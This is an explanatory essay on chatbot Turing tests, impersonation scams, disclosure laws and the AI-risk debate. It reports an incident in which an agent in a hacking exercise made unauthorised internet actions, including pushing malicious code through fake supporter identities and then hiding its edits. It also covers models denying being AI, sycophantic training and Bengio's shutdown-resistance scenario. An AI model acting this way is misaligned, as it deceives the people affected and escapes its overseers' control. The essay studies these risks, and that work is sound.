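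Figures on scams and phishing show enormous harm, but not how much of it AI caused. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years, mostly before anyone could have automated such conversations. Heiding and colleagues cite FBI figures in which reports of phishing rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023. They call this an increase of over 200%, but it is about 160%, and the period begins three years before ChatGPT.

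### Imitating someone the target knows

Someone impersonating a friend doesn't have to build trust, because the friend has already earned it. Turing tests with strangers can't measure this advantage, so Wellyanto and colleagues tested their imitation of one co-author on his friends. The friends' judgments were not significantly more accurate than chance.

The system succeeded seven times in 20, even though the friends had known the author for between two and 13 years. That result is unremarkable, because people are not very good at this task even when no machine is involved. In 30 earlier rounds among groups of friends, human impostors succeeded 13 times.

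The rules also made the real author harder to recognise. He answered two friends at once, and the players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper. They could not ask what someone had given them for their birthday, the kind of question a worried friend would ask. When the system was detected, it was often because it exaggerated. It used too many emojis and repeated a favourite greeting in the same form three times. It also ignored a reference to a trip that the author would have remembered.

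Building the system required no special hardware or further training of the model, but it did require ten years of messages, a personality test and a 2,400-word autobiography, all of which the author supplied willingly. A thief might obtain the messages but wouldn't have the rest. When the researchers asked the 20 friends at the end whether any player could have been an AI, only six had suspected it, so the friends who chose correctly weren't necessarily thinking of a machine.

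Cloned voices and faces make it harder to check who is writing. In the study of scam compounds, at least three-quarters of the 34 more recent interviewees described routine use of synthetic media, such as a brief video call with a swapped face to convince the victim that the person in the photographs exists. Asking for a call is still sensible, but a short one no longer confirms who is writing.

### The agent that invented its own supporters

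In the TaskRabbit test, people supplied the plan and the false name, but in a July 2026 incident a much more capable system supplied both. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts at the exercise, and in ten of those attempts an agent did something unauthorised on the real internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

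In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project that other people use. Volunteer maintainers usually decide which changes such a project accepts. The agent researched this project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

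Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* gives a similar account, but it relies on AISI's own report because the institute declined to be interviewed. AISI had made the conditions unusually permissive. It gave the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking and never told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task seem to require breaking the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

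It is also unclear how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was acting against real people, according to the institute's technical paper, which the software developer Willison quotes. An agent that believes a network is simulated and everyone on it is fictional might lie to them as readily as a player in a game. What the model believed matters for judging its intentions, but it does not change the messages that the maintainer received.

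This agent did far more on its own than a Turing-test witness does. Its testers gave it a goal, but it chose deception as a method, picked its target and adapted when it met resistance. It failed because the maintainer examined the code. The maintainer could judge whether the change was safe without working out whether its supporters were human.

### Should machines have to identify themselves?

Dennett, who had led the Loebner Prize committee, responded to the new chatbots in a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, calling machines that pass as human "counterfeit people". He argued that societies should outlaw them for the same reason they outlaw counterfeit money. A forged banknote harms people besides the one who accepts it, because it makes everyone less willing to trust real ones. Dennett wanted to punish those who make and pass on counterfeit people, and to require companies to build in signs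 that reveal them as machines.

The Turing-test results give some support to the comparison with counterfeit money. Judges mistook real people for machines in about a third of two-party games, so honest people are wrongly doubted when convincing fakes are common. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because a forged banknote has no honest use, while people have harmless reasons for wanting a chatbot to play a human character, including fiction, language practice and Turing tests.

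Lawmakers have mostly chosen to require disclosure rather than impose a ban. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The text adopted in 2024 applies this requirement from 2 August 2026. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to sell something or influence a vote while hiding that it is a bot. A 2024 Utah law requires businesses to disclose their use of AI when a customer asks.

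These rules should work on companies that want to obey the law, but criminals will ignore them, so much depends on whether the models refuse to claim to be human. In 2025, Gressel and colleagues gave three leading models the instructions from their WhatsApp experiment and asked them in several ways whether they were AIs. The models denied it in all 300 trials. Developers could train newer models to answer truthfully, but anyone can still download and run LLaMa-3.1-405B, which judges in the 15-minute games could not reliably tell from a person.

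Disclosure also addresses only the first step of the chain. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. Labelling would probably do more against romance scams, where the victim cares a lot about whether the other person exists. Labels can also have side effects. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* cites work by NIST, the US standards institute, in which people trusted authentic material less when its record of origin was incomplete than when it had none.

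Proof of personhood instead lets people show that they are human. An issuer checks that someone is a real person who hasn't registered before, for example by inspecting a passport or scanning an iris, and gives them a digital credential. With suitable cryptography, the person can then show a website that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one or who they are.

Such a scheme would make it harder for one program to pose as a thousand people, as the fake supporters in the AISI case did on a small scale. It would do less against a patient scammer, because the credential doesn't prove that the person who registered is the one typing, and people can sell or lend theirs. Scam compounds already buy identities to set up social media profiles, for $70 to $100 each according to the interviewees, and they hold thousands of workers whom they could force to register.

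How much anonymity people lose depends on the design. Even if websites learn nothing, the issuer has to check people's documents or bodies, and a careless or hostile issuer could keep a record of everyone who enrolled. People without papers could lose access to services that demand a credential. The people who most need to speak anonymously, such as dissidents and victims of abuse, would have to trust that the cryptography works and that their government can't force the issuer to cooperate.

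Verifying a request is often easier than telling whether it came from a machine. A company can require a second employee to approve a large payment, and a relative can call back on a number they already had. These precautions don't depend on recognising a machine, so they keep working as imitations improve, and they also stop human fraudsters.

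## What do the results add to the argument over AI risk?

In the spring of 2023, several well-known researchers cited chatbots' human-like conversation as a reason to take the dangers of AI more seriously. Critics replied that such conversation mostly misleads people about what the machines are. The Turing tests support part of each claim. Machines learned to chat like people sooner than some leading researchers had expected, and people trust them too readily. But passing the test is very little evidence that AI could escape human control, and misplaced trust is no reason to feel safe because it is itself a danger.

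### The researchers who changed their minds

On 28 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) quotes the letter's most contested question: "Should we develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us?"

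One of the signatories was Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio wrote that machines had crossed a critical threshold because they could now "pretend to be human beings". He added that he probably wouldn't have signed a year earlier. He saw a political danger, since people could use such machines to manipulate public opinion. He called the idea that GPT-4 would become autonomous "technically wrong". In discussing whether fears about AI were science fiction, he pointed to existing harms, such as discrimination and drones that can kill.

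Bengio's emphasis had changed by 25 July, when he testified before a US Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told the senators that progress had reached the milestone Turing proposed in 1950. He had once expected human-level AI to take between a few decades and a century, but now expected it to take between a few years and a couple of decades. He described how people might lose control of an AI, and said that this "may sound like science fiction, but it is sound and real computer science".

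Bengio made his claim about the milestone before there was good evidence for it. The largest test by then was "Human or Not?", in which bots had fallen well short of parity with humans, and Jones and Bergen had not yet published anything. He supported the claim by saying that ChatGPT "can feel human to many of us", which is the kind of impression people should distrust if the ELIZA objection is right. ChatGPT with no persona would probably have failed a proper test, as GPT-4o later did. The experiments of 2024 and 2025 showed that he had been roughly right about what a well-prompted model could do.

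Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the award with Bengio, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. Fortune (2023) quotes him telling MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI could outstrip people. According to TechPowerUp, he had previously thought that was "30 to 50 years or even longer away".

PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023) transcribes a television interview on 9 May in which Hinton gave his reasons. Only one of them concerned conversation. He had long treated explaining why a joke is funny as a test of real understanding, and a Google chatbot called PaLM had passed it. The other two concerned how machines learn. He estimated that ChatGPT had thousands of times more common-sense knowledge than any person but only about a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the brain. On those figures, ChatGPT holds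 at least 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection. He also said that copies of one model can each learn from different data and then pool the results by copying their connection strengths, whereas people have to share what they know in sentences.

The joke test is open to the ELIZA objection, because Hinton judged informally and didn't say how many jokes he had tried or how often PaLM failed. The objection doesn't affect the point about copying, which would hold even if no chatbot had ever fooled anyone. The storage argument's weakness is that it doesn't account for how much text a model needs, which Bengio put at tens of thousands of human lifetimes of reading. A machine that stores knowledge compactly may still be a slow learner.

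Douglas Hofstadter's change of mind was especially surprising because he had given the ELIZA effect its usual definition. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* collects excerpts from a mid-2023 interview and notes that he had energetically criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3. As quoted in *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, he said that the speed of progress had "caught me off guard", and that the end of humanity was conceivable, though not clear. He still warned about illusions. In a statement in The Decoder's *"Gödel, Escher, Bach" author Douglas Hofstadter fears AI* (2023), he called it "a deep mistake" to treat chatbots as reliable authorities on a world they had never experienced outside text. He feared that if enough people made this mistake, it would undermine truth itself.

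### The critics' reply

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered the pause letter on 31 March 2023 in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. Two years earlier they had written the "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the risks of large language models. They objected to the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds", which they said "deceives people into thinking that there is a sentient being" behind the text. In their view, this language encourages people to trust chatbots uncritically and to credit the machine with agency, when the company that built it is responsible.

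Gebru and her co-authors didn't use the term "ELIZA effect", but their argument is closely related. The difference is that they put much of the blame for the deception on the people who describe and sell the machines, whereas Weizenbaum's users fooled themselves with some help from a script.

In their statement, Gebru and her co-authors warned about harms that AI was already causing, including the exploitation of workers and a flood of synthetic media. They called for rules requiring that people always know when they are looking at machine-made content. They considered imagined future dangers a distraction from these harms. They disagreed with Bengio about which dangers deserved attention, but shared his worry about machines that pass as human.

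The statement is a weaker argument against the letter's fears about the future. It shows why the phrase "digital minds" is misleading, but an AI could do damage without being sentient. Whether future systems could become dangerous depends on what they can do, and the statement offers little evidence about that.

### What a pass adds to forecasts

A pass is also evidence about how reliable AI forecasters are. People who dismissed talk of dangerous AI often said that such AI was decades away. If many of them would have said the same about a chatbot that passes a Turing test, their other forecasts deserve less trust.

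Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 2020 one adviser gave a 5% chance that a machine would beat real people in a five-minute conversation test by 2025, and another gave a 30% chance. Once a machine had done so, someone who had trusted them equally should favor the second by six to one, but only on forecasts about conversation. How much the result should affect trust in the first adviser's other forecasts depends on why that adviser was doubtful. If the reason was a general belief that AI progresses slowly, all the adviser's long timelines become less credible. If the adviser just thought that conversation was unusually hard, the forecast about dangerous AI hardly changes.

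There is good evidence that researchers were surprised. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reported a survey of 2,778 researchers from late 2023. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2060 date in the 2022 survey. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, though nobody can say how much of the shift was due to its conversational ability. Even Marcus, who insists that the systems "still cannot be trusted", concedes that generative AI "works better than most people expected" in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, a commentary on a later Hinton interview.

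However, the pass was early only by the expectations of more recent researchers. Turing had expected machines to reach his 30% mark by about 2000, so by his timetable GPT-4 was more than 20 years late.

Researchers have also overestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2016, Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. He told PBS in 2023 that progress in reading scans had been slightly slower than he expected. Marcus makes a similar point about driverless cars, which people still couldn't trust in 2023. Errors in both directions are a reason to distrust every confident timeline, short or long. Hinton compared prediction to looking into fog and said that he couldn't see beyond about five years.

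The surprise may also mean that conversation, like chess, was easier than anyone had thought. The large effect of persona prompts suggests this too. Now that this barrier has fallen, people should be less sure that the others will hold for decades, but it is only one barrier and may have been lower than it looked.

### The missing steps between fluency and catastrophe

Bengio didn't argue that AI is dangerous because it can chat. His testimony named four factors that affect the chance of a catastrophe, and a Turing test is relevant to each of them to a different degree:

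| Factor | What Bengio means by it | What a pass adds |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who can use or alter powerful systems, and under what oversight | A little, because one of the successful models, LLaMa, is free to download |
| Misalignment | Systems that don't act as people intended | Almost nothing, because the machines deceived judges on instruction |
| Intellectual power | How capable the system is | Some evidence about conversation, little about reasoning |
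| Scope of actions | How much the system can do in the world despite society's defences | Some, because a machine that seems human can get people to act for it |

In Bengio's account of how people could lose control of an AI, someone gives it a task, and it infers that it can't complete the task if anyone switches it off. It therefore tries to stay on, which brings it into conflict with the people who want to stop it. Designers could prevent this by specifying the goal perfectly, but Bengio compares goals to contracts, which always leave loopholes because they can't cover every circumstance.

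This argument requires a machine that pursues a goal over a long period, understands that it can be stopped, and has some way of preventing that, but the machine need not be able to pass for human. Measurements of performance on long tasks and the unauthorised actions that AISI recorded in 2026 are much better evidence on these points than any Turing-test score.

In the argument over AI risk, conversation matters mainly as a way for an AI to get people to do things. Hogg (2023), in *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*, reports Hinton's prediction that AI will learn to talk people out of switching it off. Bengio likewise imagined a superhuman AI that influences people, pays them to do things or recruits criminals. The Turing tests and persuasion experiments make it more plausible that an AI without a body could get people to act for it, but they don't make it more likely that an AI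 would try to.

Bengio argued that nobody could guarantee that a superhuman AI with internet access and a bank account would be unable to copy itself, commit fraud or manipulate elections. This establishes that such harm is possible, but only from a system that doesn't exist yet. He would reply that the possibility is enough to justify precautions when a mistake might be irreversible. Whether that is right depends on how likely the harm is and how burdensome the precautions would be, and the Turing test doesn't help estimate either.

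LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 award, illustrates the gap between the two steps. Bengio told the Senate that LeCun had also come to expect human-level AI within decades, yet LeCun has publicly dismissed the fear that machines will take over. People who are equally surprised by AI's progress can reach opposite conclusions about its danger because they also hold different beliefs about goals and control.

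### Why gullibility is no comfort

The ELIZA effect supports skeptics on one point, that a person's alarm after a strange conversation with a chatbot is poor evidence about the chatbot. People had such reactions to ELIZA in 1966. Frightening transcripts and remarks about how human ChatGPT feels are therefore weak evidence of AI risk.

If people trust a machine more than it deserves, whoever controls the machine can take advantage of them, and a capable machine with a goal of its own could do so too. People are more vulnerable if even a poor imitation of intelligence can win their trust, so the ELIZA-effect objection does not show that there is nothing to worry about. Someone can consistently believe that these systems are both unintelligent and dangerous. Marcus, who doubts that they are intelligent, signed the pause letter.

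Weizenbaum drew the same lesson from ELIZA. In his 1966 paper, he suggested that it is a short step from the illusion of understanding to an illusion of "judgment deserving of credibility", and added, "A certain danger lurks there." Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum never meant ELIZA to be a chatbot. In an extract published as *How ELIZA’s Success Revealed the Pitfalls of Machine Credibility*, Shrager regrets that Weizenbaum didn't go on to use the program to study how people interpret computer output.

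Weizenbaum spent much of his later career on the warning, as Smithsonian Magazine recounts. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) traces how it developed. In 1972, Weizenbaum wrote that once people defer to "what the machine says", no human is responsible for it any longer and nobody has a basis for challenging it. In 1976, he accepted that computers might sometimes make correct judicial or psychiatric decisions, but argued that they "ought not be given such tasks", because they would reach those decisions on grounds no human should accept. He also worried that people were becoming dependent on systems they no longer understood.

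Weizenbaum feared that people would hand over their judgment to machines that had none, while Bengio feared machines that would resist being switched off. The first problem would make the second worse, because people who have come to rely on a system and credit it with good judgment will be slower to notice when it goes wrong and more reluctant to turn it off.

In a 1962 paper, written before ELIZA, Weizenbaum proposed scoring an "artificially intelligent" program by multiplying the share of observers it fools by the time they take to catch on. A Turing test measures the share fooled and sets an upper limit on the time. Neither measure applies to his secretary, who confided in ELIZA although she knew it was a program.

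### People who know that it is a machine

Like Weizenbaum's secretary, millions of people now confide in ChatGPT or talk to companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, while knowing that no human is typing. A Turing test can't detect this kind of attachment, because these users would correctly identify the chatbot as a machine.

OpenAI published figures in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated what share of users showed certain signs in a given week. The last column applies those shares to the 800 million weekly users that the company claimed at the time:

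| Sign in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indications of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These are measured rates of distress among users, but they don't show that ChatGPT caused it. Many people have such thoughts without using a chatbot, and some may turn to one because they are already unwell. The signs are also so rare that small errors matter. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one healthy user in 3,000, false alarms would account for almost half of the 0.07%. Only OpenAI can check, because it used its own definitions and data.

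In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and other Anthropic researchers used software to examine 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, for signs that it might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, with higher rates when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Users tended to rate the worrying conversations more favorably than others. The researchers were measuring the potential for harm and couldn't follow users to see what happened next.

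That last finding matters because developers train chatbots partly on users' approval. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that had matched real people in Jones and Bergen's student replication, because the updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Nobody had set out to exploit users' weaknesses, but the training process rewarded responses that users liked, including agreement.

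Experiments can provide better evidence about causes. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have led them to use it more. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

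*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. But the research followed people for a week at most. A chatbot could comfort people in the short term and still become a substitute for company if they used it heavily for months.

The most serious harms are known from individual cases. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a companion app, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The app carried a notice that everything its characters said was made up. A federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025, and the two sides agreed to settle in January 2026. Neither the ruling nor the settlement establishes what caused his death. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his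 suicide, and the company denied responsibility. Psychiatrists and journalists have also described people whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots. Such reports show how harm might happen, for example when a chatbot keeps agreeing with a false belief, but they can't show how common the harm is.

These cases also show a limit of the remedy that Gebru and her co-authors proposed. A label identifying text as machine-made protects people who would otherwise be deceived, but it does much less for those who become attached despite having read it.

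Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, expects the problem to grow. In his August 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he warned of "seemingly conscious AI", a system that shows all the outward signs of consciousness without being conscious. He thought developers could build one within two or three years by giving existing models a long memory, an empathetic personality and a habit of claiming to have feelings. His main fear was that people would become so convinced such systems were conscious that they would campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He wanted companies to design assistants that don't claim to have experiences or suggest that they can suffer.

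The persona results make his technical forecast credible, since a page of instructions was enough to make GPT-4.5 seem more human than real people. His confidence that such a system would have no inner life is harder to justify. He is right that sounding conscious isn't evidence of consciousness in a machine trained on human writing. But by the same reasoning, a machine trained to deny having feelings could still have them.
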